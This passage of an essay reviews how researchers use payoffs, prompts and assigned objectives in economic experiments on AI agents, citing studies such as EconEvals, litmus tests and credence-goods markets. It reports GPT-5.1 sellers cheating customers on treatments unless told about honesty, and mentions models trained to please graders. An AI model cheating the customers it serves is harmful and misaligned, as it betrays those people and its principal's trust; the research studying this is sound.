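Smith's statement of nonsatiation also assumes an "autonomous individual". He was mainly thinking of subjects who care about other people's rewards, but AI agents raise a different problem because they act for a principal. Suppose a purchasing agent turns down 20 points out of 100 because the split is unfair. We would call this a willingness to pay for fairness in a person, but the agent is spending the money of its principal, who might have preferred the 20 points.

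The prompt "you receive 20 points" doesn't make clear whether "you" means the model or its principal. Mistral Small 3.1 made very different offers as an adviser than as a player, so the ambiguity can matter a lot. The experimenter can resolve this by naming the principal and telling the agent to maximize that person's earnings. The points then define a task, and nobody has to assume that they reward the model.

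### Rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, what developers call a reward is a score used to adjust the model, not a payment to it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader, often another program, scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. If one answer scores 1 and another scores 0, the algorithm raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. It repeats this over many prompts.

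The training score is used to calculate changes to the model's parameters. In the usual setup, the model does not read the score, and once developers release the model with fixed parameters, nobody needs to compute one. A wage influences a worker who expects to receive it. Training is more like dog breeding, where repeatedly choosing the friendliest puppies produces friendly dogs without rewarding any of them.

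Training can still leave a model with something like a goal. For example, a model that scored well by pleasing graders may go on trying to please whoever wrote the prompt. But the experimenter didn't choose that goal and can't infer its strength from the payoff table, so it belongs with the habits that compete with the payoffs to influence the model's choices.

An experimenter could also use a model's earnings in a game as the training score. The payoffs would then shape behavior, but the training would produce a different model. The experimenter would still have to test the original model to learn how it behaves when it faces those payoffs. By contrast, showing a model its earnings from earlier rounds only adds information to the prompt.

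### Three jobs that payment does

Paying human subjects fixes their goal, so the experimenter knows what they are trying to get. It also motivates effort and gives subjects a reason to answer truthfully when they might otherwise distort their answers. Read (2005), in *Monetary incentives, what are they good for?*, instead divides the effects of payment into mental exertion, focus and emotion, and argues that experimenters can often produce them without money. Ortmann and Hertwig (2006), in *Monetary Incentives*, replied that Read had misrepresented their analysis of the evidence.

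That evidence is mostly about effort, and it is mixed. Smith and Walker's *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (1993) surveyed 31 studies. In several, higher rewards moved average results toward the predictions of rational models, and in virtually all, they reduced the scatter around the predicted outcome. Camerer and Hogarth's *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (1999) reviewed 74 studies and found that the most common result was no effect on average performance. Camerer and Hogarth chose the studies informally and invited readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures.

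Gneezy also discusses a review of 186 studies by Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann. Only ten of the studies systematically varied payment, and five of those found no significant main effect on performance. Hertwig and Ortmann still concluded that pay often brings decisions closer to the theoretical standard and can make them much less variable.

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixture by comparing a subject to a producer with labor and capital. Effort is the labor, and skills and rules of thumb are the capital. Extra effort helps only if the subject has the skills that the task calls for. These results come from their review:

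| Task | Lower or no performance pay | Higher performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Recall items from a list of 28 accounting controls | 9.8 items | 12.0 items |
| Recognize those items on a new list | 15.8 items | 16.3 items |
| Recall which noun went with a digit | 18% correct | 55% correct |
| Predict which students won honors | 66% correct | 63% correct |

In the honors task, the experimenters gave subjects a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Subjects who earned ten cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it and rely on their own judgment, which was less accurate.

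Pay can also worsen performance by changing how people see a task. Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that people who received a small payment for IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing. In what psychologists and economists call crowding out, an outside reward weakens the wish to do something for its own sake. Very large rewards can cause choking, in which people try harder and perform worse. Dan Ariely and colleagues found this in tasks that needed memory, creativity or motor skill. When Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi more than a month's pay for avoiding common reasoning errors, participants spent 40 percent longer on their answers, which improved only marginally or not at all.

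The closest thing a model has to effort is the amount of computation behind an answer, and the experimenter largely controls that. Belotti and colleagues set models with adjustable reasoning effort to "high" and capped every response at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In their tests, verbal offers of money had no detectable effect on accuracy. Direct requests for good work can do more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman found that such requests improved writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. An experimenter who wants more effort from a model can therefore change a setting or ask for it.

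A defender of model experiments can fairly reply that pay often doesn't change people's behavior either. Camerer and Hogarth found that higher incentives didn't substantially change average behavior in markets, bargaining or choices among gambles. If so, the lack of payment alone can't invalidate the same experiments on models.

This is a good but partial answer to anyone who thinks unpaid choices are worthless. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, a disproportionate share of the effects came from moving from no performance pay to some, and experiments on models never introduce such pay. When pay did change behavior in games and gambles, it made people less generous and less willing to take risks. Camerer and Hogarth think unpaid subjects present themselves in a socially desirable light. A model trained on human approval may have a similar bias, with no payment to correct it.

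Risk experiments show most clearly how hypothetical choices can differ from real ones. Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people choices between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90. People became much more cautious as real prizes grew, but the same increases in hypothetical prizes made little difference. A study that offers a model ever larger imaginary prizes repeats only the hypothetical half of this experiment, so if the model's choices barely change, that is little evidence of how it would handle real stakes.

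Researchers also cannot treat low variation in a model's answers as a sign that the payoffs worked. The most consistent benefit of paying people is that their answers vary less, but an experimenter can usually reduce variation in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, which has nothing to do with incentives.

Experimenters can use instructions instead of payment to set a model's goal. Wang and colleagues recommend telling the model to maximize its hypothetical payoffs, since nobody can pay it. GPT-4o gave up points under such an instruction, so the instruction doesn't guarantee control. But it gives the experimenter a stated goal to compare the model's choices with, and a later design can build on this by assigning an objective and measuring how well the agent meets it.

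### Truthful answers when nothing is at stake

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method depends on a penalty for misstating a value. Suppose a mug is worth 6 dollars to a buyer, and a random draw sets the price anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars. If she states 8, she also buys at prices between 6 and 8, paying on average 1 dollar more than the mug is worth to her. There is a 20 percent chance of a price in that range, so the overstatement costs her 20 cents on average. Stating 4 costs the same, because she misses profitable purchases at prices between 4 and 6. In general, an error of d dollars costs d²/20 dollars on average.

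These penalties are small even for people. An error of one dollar costs five cents, which is one reason to worry about careless answers. A model that receives no mug and pays no price loses nothing whatever it answers. The procedure therefore gives it no reason to prefer 6 to 8 or to 800, and amounts to an ordinary question.

There may also be no true value for the method to uncover, since a model has no use for a mug. If the agent is shopping for a principal, the true value belongs to the principal, who also bears the loss from a bad bid. An experimenter could tell the agent that the mug is worth 6 dollars to its principal and see whether it bids 6. That would be a useful test of whether the agent can work out the best bid, but it wouldn't reveal anything the agent wants.

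Wang and colleagues suggest that this loss matters less than it seems. They argue that models may have no intrinsic utility function, because externally imposed training rules determine their output. A model would then have less reason than a person to misreport, and misreporting is the problem that incentives are meant to solve. They attribute models' false statements to training data, training processes and the way programs select words, rather than to strategic deception.

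Complicated incentives don't always help people tell the truth either. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a popular payment rule for reporting beliefs on participants who knew the correct probability. When they explained the payments in detail, error rates rose above 40 percent and only 15 percent of participants consistently reported the truth. Truthful answers were most common when they withheld the payment figures.

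So leaving out the payment rule may make little difference in an experiment on a model. But a model's answer can mislead even when the model isn't answering strategically. If training has taught it to give the answer that sounds fair, its stated generosity may be a poor predictor of how it will act as a purchasing agent. And if Wang and colleagues are right that a model may have no utility function, there may be no underlying preference for the model to misreport or for the experiment to measure.

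### Promises nobody keeps

Researchers who reuse instructions from human experiments can end up telling a model something false. For example, the instructions may say that the experimenter will pick one round at random and pay the subject for it, which is untrue for a model unless the prompt makes clear that the payment is imaginary. Wang and colleagues list avoiding deception among the principles of human experiments and also recommend keeping the usual payment scheme so that results are comparable. A researcher can follow both pieces of advice only by labeling the payments as hypothetical, as Lu and colleagues did.

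It's less clear who would be harmed by an unkept promise. Gneezy describes a narrow ethical rule, that experimenters must pay what they promise, and a broader one, that deceiving subjects is wrong whatever happens to the money. The narrow rule is hard to apply to a subject that can't own anything, but the broader one doesn't depend on the subject ending up poorer.

The practical argument against deceiving subjects is that people remember it and may stop believing experimenters. A model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last experiment, so distrust can't spread in quite the same way.

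Distrust of promised payments could spread through training data instead. Researchers publish their prompts and results, and developers may train later models on that text. A future model could then pick up the pattern that payments offered in experiments are fake. One laboratory's unkept promises would affect every later researcher who used that model, including one who intended to donate money to charity according to its choices. This is a guess about future training, and developers could filter such material out. But the harm would fall on other people's experiments, and Gneezy considers that kind of harm the best reason for the norm.

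Psychologists have already supplied plenty of material for such a pattern, since their field permits deception under some conditions and requires researchers to explain it to subjects, usually afterward. Gneezy doubts that participants in online studies can tell which researchers follow the economists' rule against deception, and a model that has learned from papers in both fields may be no better able to tell.

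Doubt can also change what a game measures. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and J. Bernard Moore found that strict anonymity in a dictator game seemed to make people doubt whether the other player existed, which made their generosity hard to interpret. The problem is more extreme for a model dividing imaginary money with an imaginary person, because the model loses nothing by giving away half the money or all of it.

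Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson avoided deception by telling their subjects that they would face both real and simulated players and would earn money only from games against the real ones. A researcher can likewise tell a model that the payoffs are hypothetical and that the other player is a program. If the model's choices then change, the original result depended partly on the false description.

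### How far imagined profit can go

Smith himself offers the best defense of unpaid experiments, because he accepted make-believe profit as a motive for subjects who prefer more of it to less. A model could count as such a subject if its choices reliably favored higher payoffs.

In some tasks, language models choose as if they valued the payoffs. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 budget decisions involving risk, both models had average consistency scores of 1.000, compared with averages of 0.881 to 0.980 in similar experiments on people. By Afriat's theorem, choices this consistent fit a utility function that rises with the payoffs, or come extremely close. But removing the hypothetical payment made no substantial difference, so the promise of payment probably didn't produce the consistency.

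Smith's defense is weaker for dictator, trust and ultimatum games, where a model may have learned that sharing is the right answer. Models also show something like the variability he expected from role-playing. In Wang and colleagues' games, changing the answer format from an open question to multiple choice significantly shifted the results in 55 percent of comparisons across four models and five roles.

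Gneezy suggests that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so hypothetical payoffs may be enough for an experimenter who only needs the direction. Such payoffs would support a finding that GPT-4o cooperates more when cooperation costs it less. They give much less support to an exact guilt weight of 0.67, which is the kind of number an evaluator needs to predict what an agent will do at new stakes.

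## The case for assigning an objective and measuring performance against it

When a purchasing agent overpays, its principal loses money whether or not the model has preferences. In a third approach to experiments on AI agents, the evaluator therefore tells the agent what to achieve and for whom, then scores it on what the principal ends up with, instead of pretending to pay the model. An assigned objective is a goal that someone gives an agent by instruction or training and that an evaluator uses to score its performance.

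Much of Smith's method still applies after the change. In the earlier example of a buyer who does best with two units, the evaluator can tell an agent to maximize the earnings of its principal, who will receive the redemption money. An agent that buys three units earns its principal 1.50 instead of 2.00, which is 75 percent of the optimum. As in a cash market, the evaluator knows the best choice in advance and can calculate how much money any other choice loses.

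Measuring performance against an assigned objective doesn't show what the model itself prefers. Smith could rely on his subjects preferring more money, but an instruction provides no such guarantee, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the model cares about money or about its principal. A company choosing a purchasing agent doesn't need to know this. It does need to know why an agent falls short, because bad arithmetic may require a stronger model rather than a clearer instruction. The score alone doesn't identify the cause, since an agent that buys the third unit scores 75 percent whether it miscalculated or a habit from training overrode the instruction.

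### Tasks with a known best answer

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes three business tasks that follow this approach. An agent works on each task for 100 periods. In each period it can look up information, write notes to itself and take one action, and a program then returns the result. The instructions state the goal but leave out facts the agent needs, so it has to learn them by experimenting.

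In the procurement task, the agent buys equipment for as many workers as possible within a budget. The products fall into k categories. For each category, the program multiplies the quantity of each product by its effectiveness and adds these up to get a total S. The number of workers supported is

(S<sub>1</sub> × S<sub>2</sub> × … × S<sub>k</sub>)<sup>1/k</sup>.

With two categories and totals of 4 and 9, the purchase supports six workers. Spending the whole budget on one category supports nobody, because the other total is zero. The agent sees each product's price but not its effectiveness. The agent's score is the number of workers its best plan supports, divided by the largest number the budget allows.

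In the scheduling task, the agent matches workers with jobs without seeing either side's preferences. After each proposal, the program reports one or more blocking pairs, each made up of a worker and a job that prefer each other to their current matches. The score depends on how many blocking pairs remain at the end. If a random assignment would leave 40 on average and the agent's leaves 10, the agent scores 75 out of 100.

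In the pricing task, the agent sets prices to maximize profit while demand drifts steadily or moves in cycles. The agent's score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a share of what perfect pricing would have earned.

Because a program generates the tasks, Fish and colleagues can make them harder by making them bigger.

| Task | Basic | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement: products | 12 | 30 | 100 |
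| Scheduling: workers and jobs | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Pricing: products | 1 | 4 | 10 |

They ran eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on 12 random versions of each task at each difficulty level. On hard scheduling, GPT-4o scored 3.2 and GPT-5 scored 90.5. Scores on the hard level rose with release date by about 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 99.6 on hard procurement, so that level is now too easy to distinguish the best models. Evaluators of current agents would have to generate larger versions.

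The records also help explain the low scores. In hard scheduling, weaker agents more often proposed assignments containing a blocking pair that the program had already reported to them. In pricing, GPT-5's notes were mostly about small local experiments, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's notes contained estimates of how fast the market was drifting. Gemini's prices closely followed the moving optimum in 10 of the 12 single-product markets.

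A chatbot that answers 70 percent of hard questions correctly may be very useful, but a procurement agent that scores 70 percent wastes almost a third of what its budget could have achieved. Fish and colleagues suggest that a business with thin margins might need scores above 90 or 95 percent before a procurement agent was worth using.

The optimum is easiest to determine when the agent acts alone. *Market-Bench* (2026), by contrast, has 20 models compete as retailers that bid for stock, set prices and write slogans. Only a few consistently increased their capital, and many roughly broke even. Capital growth directly measures what a principal would care about, but a retailer's profit depends on its rivals, so the same agent could do well against some and badly against others.

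### Capability and tendency

An agent's capability is how well it can reach a stated goal, and its tendency is what it does when the instructions leave a choice open. Fish and colleagues saw the difference in the procurement task, where newer reasoning models tried a larger share of new purchase plans than older ones, but trying more plans had no clear relationship with the score.

Litmus tests measure an agent's tendencies when it has two conflicting goals and no guidance on how to weigh them. Each test produces three scores. The litmus score describes the trade-off the agent made, and the reliability score describes how consistently it made that trade-off. The competency score comes from a separate run with a single clear goal and shows whether the agent could have acted differently.

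In one litmus test, the agent chooses for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later. The researchers vary the sum and the delay, repeat each question 20 times, and find the interest rate that best fits the answers. For the competency score, they tell the agent which rate the user wants. At 5 percent a year, compounded continuously, 100 dollars now is worth 105.13 dollars in a year, so the agent should choose to wait for 106 dollars in a year but not for 105.

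The other main test is about fairness at work. For 30 periods, an agent assigns tasks of different sizes to four workers, the best of whom is 19 times as productive as the worst. Pay depends only on the size of the task. The agent is instructed to maximize the company's revenue and to minimize differences in total pay. Suppose the tasks have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the workers' productivities are 1, 7, 13 and 19. Always giving the largest task to the most productive worker brings in 1,300 per period. Rotating the tasks so that everyone earns the same brings in 1,000 on average. In the actual test, equalizing pay reduced revenue by roughly 30 percent. A litmus score of 0 means the agent chose equality, and a score of 1 means it chose revenue.

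Here are the results for six of the 16 models:

| Model | Implied yearly interest rate | Equality (0) or revenue (1) | Competency on the work test | Reliability on the work test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
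| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.33 is hard to interpret because the model wasn't good at reaching either goal when given only one. Claude 4.5 Opus could maximize revenue when told to, so its score of 0.01 reflects a real tendency toward equal pay. Claude 4.1 Opus was just as capable, but its runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a manager who relied on its average of 0.19 would sometimes get close to the opposite policy.

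A competency run would also make GPT-4o's guilt weight easier to interpret. If an agent that shares money can maximize its principal's earnings when told to, a misunderstanding of the payoffs doesn't explain the sharing, though the evaluator still wouldn't know what does.

Fish and colleagues repeated the money question for six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in the scores, and the name had no significant effect. But these tendencies may not carry over when more than a name changes. GPT-4o's treatment of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma went from one extreme to the other when the instructions changed more substantially.

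Fish and colleagues also compared the work test with a study in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Companies whose models leaned more toward equal pay also had models that raters saw as more favorable to the Democratic Party. They call this evidence preliminary. The comparison covers only four companies, and political slant is quite different from a business decision. They use the scores mainly to rank models, and don't conclude from Gemini's score of 0.69 that it favors efficiency in every setting.

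### Sellers who know more than their customers

Assigned objectives can also change how a whole market works. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied credence goods, services that customers can't easily judge even after buying them, such as car repairs and medical treatment. Four sellers and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1, traded in each market.

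Each customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Each seller posts a price for each treatment. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.60.

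If sellers care only about profit, theory predicts that they will always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Customers will expect this, and competition will push that price down to 3. A customer then earns 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average, just enough to make buying worthwhile, and the seller earns 1. The eight traders together earn 12 per round, half of the 24 they could earn if every seller were honest.

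The researchers used one sentence in the prompt to give sellers one of three objectives: maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximize the two parties' total payoff. A fourth group got no objective. The table shows average results per round in 16-round markets where customers could not recognize sellers or check the treatment. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter. Efficiency is the market's gain over no trading, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

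| Sellers | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Profit per seller | Profit per customer | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 2.36 | 1.21 | 13% |
| No objective | 100% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 47% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Fairness | 2% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 89% |
| Total payoff | 6% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 87% |

(The human sellers also received 1.60 when they stayed out of the market, which the AI sellers did not, so their profits aren't strictly comparable.)

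Adding one sentence about honesty to the instructions took sellers from almost always cheating about big problems to almost always being honest about them. Without that sentence, they cheated this way about as often as when they were told to think only of themselves. A business that deployed this model as a seller without mentioning honesty might therefore find that it cheats, at least when the instructions describe a game with payoffs.

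Surprisingly, sellers told to maximize their own payoff earned less than sellers given no objective in all four versions of the 16-round market. When customers could check which treatment they had received, sellers with the fairness objective also earned more than those pursuing their own payoff. These results don't mean that a business should tell its agent to ignore profit, because every seller in a market had the same objective. When one cut its prices, the others could follow, and all of them earned less. To learn which instruction is best for a single principal, an evaluator would have to mix sellers with different objectives in the same market.

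The sellers pursuing total payoff lost money because the price doesn't affect that total as long as the customer buys. It only moves money from the customer to the seller. A seller with this objective can attract customers by charging almost nothing and still do exactly what the prompt asked. In a one-round version where customers could check the treatment, these sellers charged about 3 on average for the treatment that cost them 6.

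Scoring each side by its principal's payoff also shows when customers buy unwisely. In that version, sellers with no objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Since the cheap treatment had a larger margin, customers should have expected to receive it whatever their problem. Buying it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.60 from staying out, but every customer bought. When customers in the 16-round market could recognize sellers who maximized their own payoff, the four customers earned 55 in total, though they would have earned 102 by never buying.

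### Budgets and permissions as incentives

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that text alone can't give an agent a reason to pursue the principal's objective. The paper proposes three requirements for an incentive. First, the principal must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. Second, it must depend on verified results, since an agent rewarded based on its own report can claim success regardless of what it did. Third, it must change what the agent can do or what it gets. For example, an agent could earn or lose a larger computing budget, access to a stronger model, or permission to send emails or spend money, depending on its record.

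The argument rests on a proposition about an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If two arrangements give the agent the same possible actions and payoffs, the same action is best under both. A promised bonus that the agent can never spend changes only what it has read. Su calls the proposition trivial and accepts that wording can still affect a model, because models are sensitive to text. But this kind of effect doesn't depend on results and can disappear when a new conversation begins.

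Su compared the effects of wording and resources on 60 office tasks with checkable answers, 15 each of calendar scheduling, table calculations, questions about documents, and project planning. Half the runs used neutral wording, and the other half pressured the agent by saying that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Separately, half the runs gave every task to a small DeepSeek model with one attempt and 1,200 tokens for thinking. The other half sent the more valuable tasks to a larger Kimi model with 3,000 tokens, checked every answer, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. Each of the four combinations of wording and resources covered all 60 tasks, for 240 runs in total.

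| Wording | Resources | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90% | 0.82 |
| Pressure | Fixed | 87% | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Extra | 100% | 3.96 |
| Pressure | Extra | 100% | 3.71 |

The pressure had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). The extra resources raised success by 10 percentage points with neutral wording (p = 0.032) and by about 13 points with pressure (p = 0.008). Nearly all the failures were in calendar scheduling, where the small model solved 60 percent of tasks under neutral wording. The abstract gives p = 0.008 for the improvement from 60 to 100 percent on those tasks, but that value comes from the runs with pressure.

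With neutral wording, the setup with extra resources also cost 4.8 times as much as the cheaper one, assuming that the larger model's tokens cost four times as much as the smaller one's. At that ratio, a setup that always succeeds gives more value per unit of cost only if the cheaper one succeeds less than 21 percent of the time (1/4.8). The cheaper setup succeeded 90 percent of the time, so the principal paid a lot for the last 10 percentage points. The extra spending could still be sensible if a missed meeting is expensive.

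The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model with a second try solves more tasks, but much weaker evidence about incentives. Su changed the model, the thinking budget, the checking and the number of attempts together. Su also allocated the extra resources by the value of the task, so no agent earned them through good work, and gave the second attempt to agents that had failed. The test therefore doesn't meet Su's own requirement that an incentive depend on verified success. The null result for pressure is also limited, since three of the four kinds of task left almost no room for improvement.

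In Su's larger simulation, agents earn budgets and authority as they work through 3,000 tasks, and the full scheme more than doubled the value produced per unit of cost. But Su programmed the agents to respond to incentives, and even then changing the size of their bonuses made no significant difference. Cutting their authority to the second-lowest level reduced value per unit of cost by 75 percent. Budgets and permissions probably matter first because they let an agent do more, and it remains to be shown that a real model will change how it works now to get more of them later.

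### Wording, gaps and excess

Because one sentence changed GPT-5.1 from cheating to selling honestly, a critic can fairly say that Erlei and Meub measured obedience to that sentence. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to know the model's character, but less so for someone evaluating a product, because deployed agents also come with written instructions and obedience to them is part of what the evaluator needs to measure. The evaluator can write the same objective in several ways and report how much the results vary. This tests only the wordings the evaluator tries, though, and researchers tend to write more carefully than a busy shop owner setting up an agent.

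Real instructions are also incomplete. A traveler who asks for the cheapest flight probably doesn't want three connections and a night in an airport. The evaluator can run the same task with a full objective, a partial one and none, and see what the agent does with the missing parts. Litmus tests do this systematically, and Fish and colleagues recommend them when users can't fully state their preferences.

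Work is harder to test when nobody can write down a good objective for it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI can do whole jobs. Many jobs include finding out what the client wants, and an evaluator who sets the objective has already done that part for the agent.

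An agent can also follow its objective too well. Su warns that if the principal's measure of value is wrong, a more responsive agent will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. The sellers who gave their services away are a mild example. In the same market, a seller who maximizes its own payoff by cheating every customer gets an excellent score if the evaluator counts only the payoff to the seller's principal. Agents that learn to keep prices high together would also score well.

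An evaluator can handle this by adding limits to the objective, such as a ban on charging for work the seller didn't do, and counting how often the agent breaks them. The evaluator should also report how everyone else in the market fared, along with the principal's payoff. In Erlei and Meub's markets, that means reporting the customers' losses and the rate of cheating with the sellers' profits, because a business that sees only the profits can't tell whether they came from cheating.

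## Whether stated payoffs change what models do

Experimenters who study AI agents state payoffs in the prompt, either as a hypothetical reward or as a measure of what the principal earns. They vary these payoffs to see whether the model's behavior changes. The results are easy to misread because only some changes in payoffs should alter behavior.

Take the buyer whose three units were worth 5, 4 and 3, and who did best by buying two at a price of 3.50. If the experimenter multiplies the values and the price by ten, two units are still best. If she lowers only the price, to 2.90, the third unit becomes worth buying. Multiplying everything changes the scale of the payoffs, while lowering the price changes the relative payoffs. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff prefers action A to action B when A pays more on average, and for any positive number λ,

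λ × E[A] > λ × E[B] exactly when E[A] > E[B].

A model that plays the same way at every scale may therefore be ignoring the payoffs or following them exactly. GPT-4o's steady play at $5,000 a point is consistent with both. Its weak response to changes in the cost of cooperating is better evidence of how much the payoffs affect its play.

The prediction that scale won't matter also assumes that nothing outside the payoff table affects the choice. A worker's boredom doesn't grow when her piece rate does, so a higher rate can make her work harder. Similarly, if a model has a habit of cooperating and the strength of that habit is fixed, the model should drop it once enough points are at stake, provided it gives points any weight. If behavior changes with scale, something besides the payoff ratios is affecting it.

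Payoffs can affect which choices a model makes or how well it does a task. In a game, they determine which action is better. On an exam question, the model already has instructions to answer correctly, so a promised reward can help only by making it try harder.

### Tips, threats and piece rates

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has claimed that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim and the similar advice to offer tips. They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations, including offers of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

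Neither tips nor threats had a general effect. On the science questions, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, as were 10 of the 40 on the engineering questions. At a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two in each set. Some of the other differences came from distraction. One prompt contained a forwarded email saying the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials, and Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question. The most notable gain was close to 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions, with a prompt that promised a billion dollars to an expert whose mother needed cancer treatment. The same prompt didn't produce a similar gain in the other models.

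Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35. But with 25 attempts per prompt, two runs of the same prompt would typically differ by about 14 points on a question that a model gets right half the time. Some of the largest changes among hundreds of questions are therefore probably due to chance. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

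Belotti and colleagues tested a more ordinary incentive, a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, on tasks that economists use to measure human effort. They gave 23 models eight tasks under five sets of instructions. Four sets combined pay or no pay with including or omitting a sentence that told the model it was a human participant. The fifth was a neutral prompt that mentioned neither pay nor being human.

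| Instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No pay | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no pay | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each figure averages 3,680 answers, so an effect of three percentage points would probably have been visible. For individual models and tasks, the bonus usually changed the score by at most two answers out of 20, in no consistent direction. The regression tables include several p-values above 1, which is impossible, so the plain averages are better evidence.

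Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that models have "no effort margin", meaning that each query triggers a fixed computation and the model always works as hard as its architecture allows. That isn't true of current reasoning models, which can use more or less computation to answer a question. According to *Exstill* (2026), increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

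But the operator chooses that setting, and it remains unclear whether a promise in the prompt can have a similar effect. The test was unlikely to detect one because the researchers had already set adjustable models to high effort and marked any answer that exceeded their token limit as wrong. A model that reasoned longer because of the bonus might have lost points.

Some of the tasks also left little or no room for improvement. The models averaged 100 percent on addition and 94 percent on decoding letters. They averaged only 25 percent on sudoku and 27 percent on counting zeros in a grid, but more thinking may not help if a model misreads the image. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem on other benchmarks, where higher effort settings often increase thinking but improve accuracy only slightly. Counting the tokens a model uses under each set of instructions would measure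 its effort more directly.

### Rewards chosen for each model

A model has no use for fifty cents, so perhaps these experiments offered the wrong reward. To address this, Zhou and Ackerman first measured which outcomes each model prefers. They had seven models make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach. Other choices involved people of different religions or countries, or rival government policies. They fitted a ranking for each model to these choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices they had held back.

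They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts in each pair differed only in that outcome, with one taken from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome, and they saw each pair in both orders.

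The researchers tested 75 pairs for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome, for a total of 8,400 pairs. They also ran three comparisons that didn't use the rankings. The percentages below leave out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Direct request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
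| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 95 percent interval for the highly ranked outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, which is compatible with no effect or a very small one. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit, whereas direct requests for effort helped in 25 of them. When success would fund a harmful cause, the models wrote worse, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

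Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the highly ranked outcomes were not attractive enough. Larger gaps in a model's ranking didn't reliably lead to larger gaps in essay quality, and models wrote no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with no outcome attached. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

The judging is a weaker part of the design, because the judges declared more than half of the main pairs ties and tended to choose longer entries. Direct requests for effort made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to length. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, since the requests also made translations more fluent.

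Zhou and Ackerman call the difference between what models choose and what improves their work a utility–behavior gap. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's preferences may therefore help predict its other choices without motivating it to work harder. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost, so larger models could behave differently.

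### The same dilemma in different units

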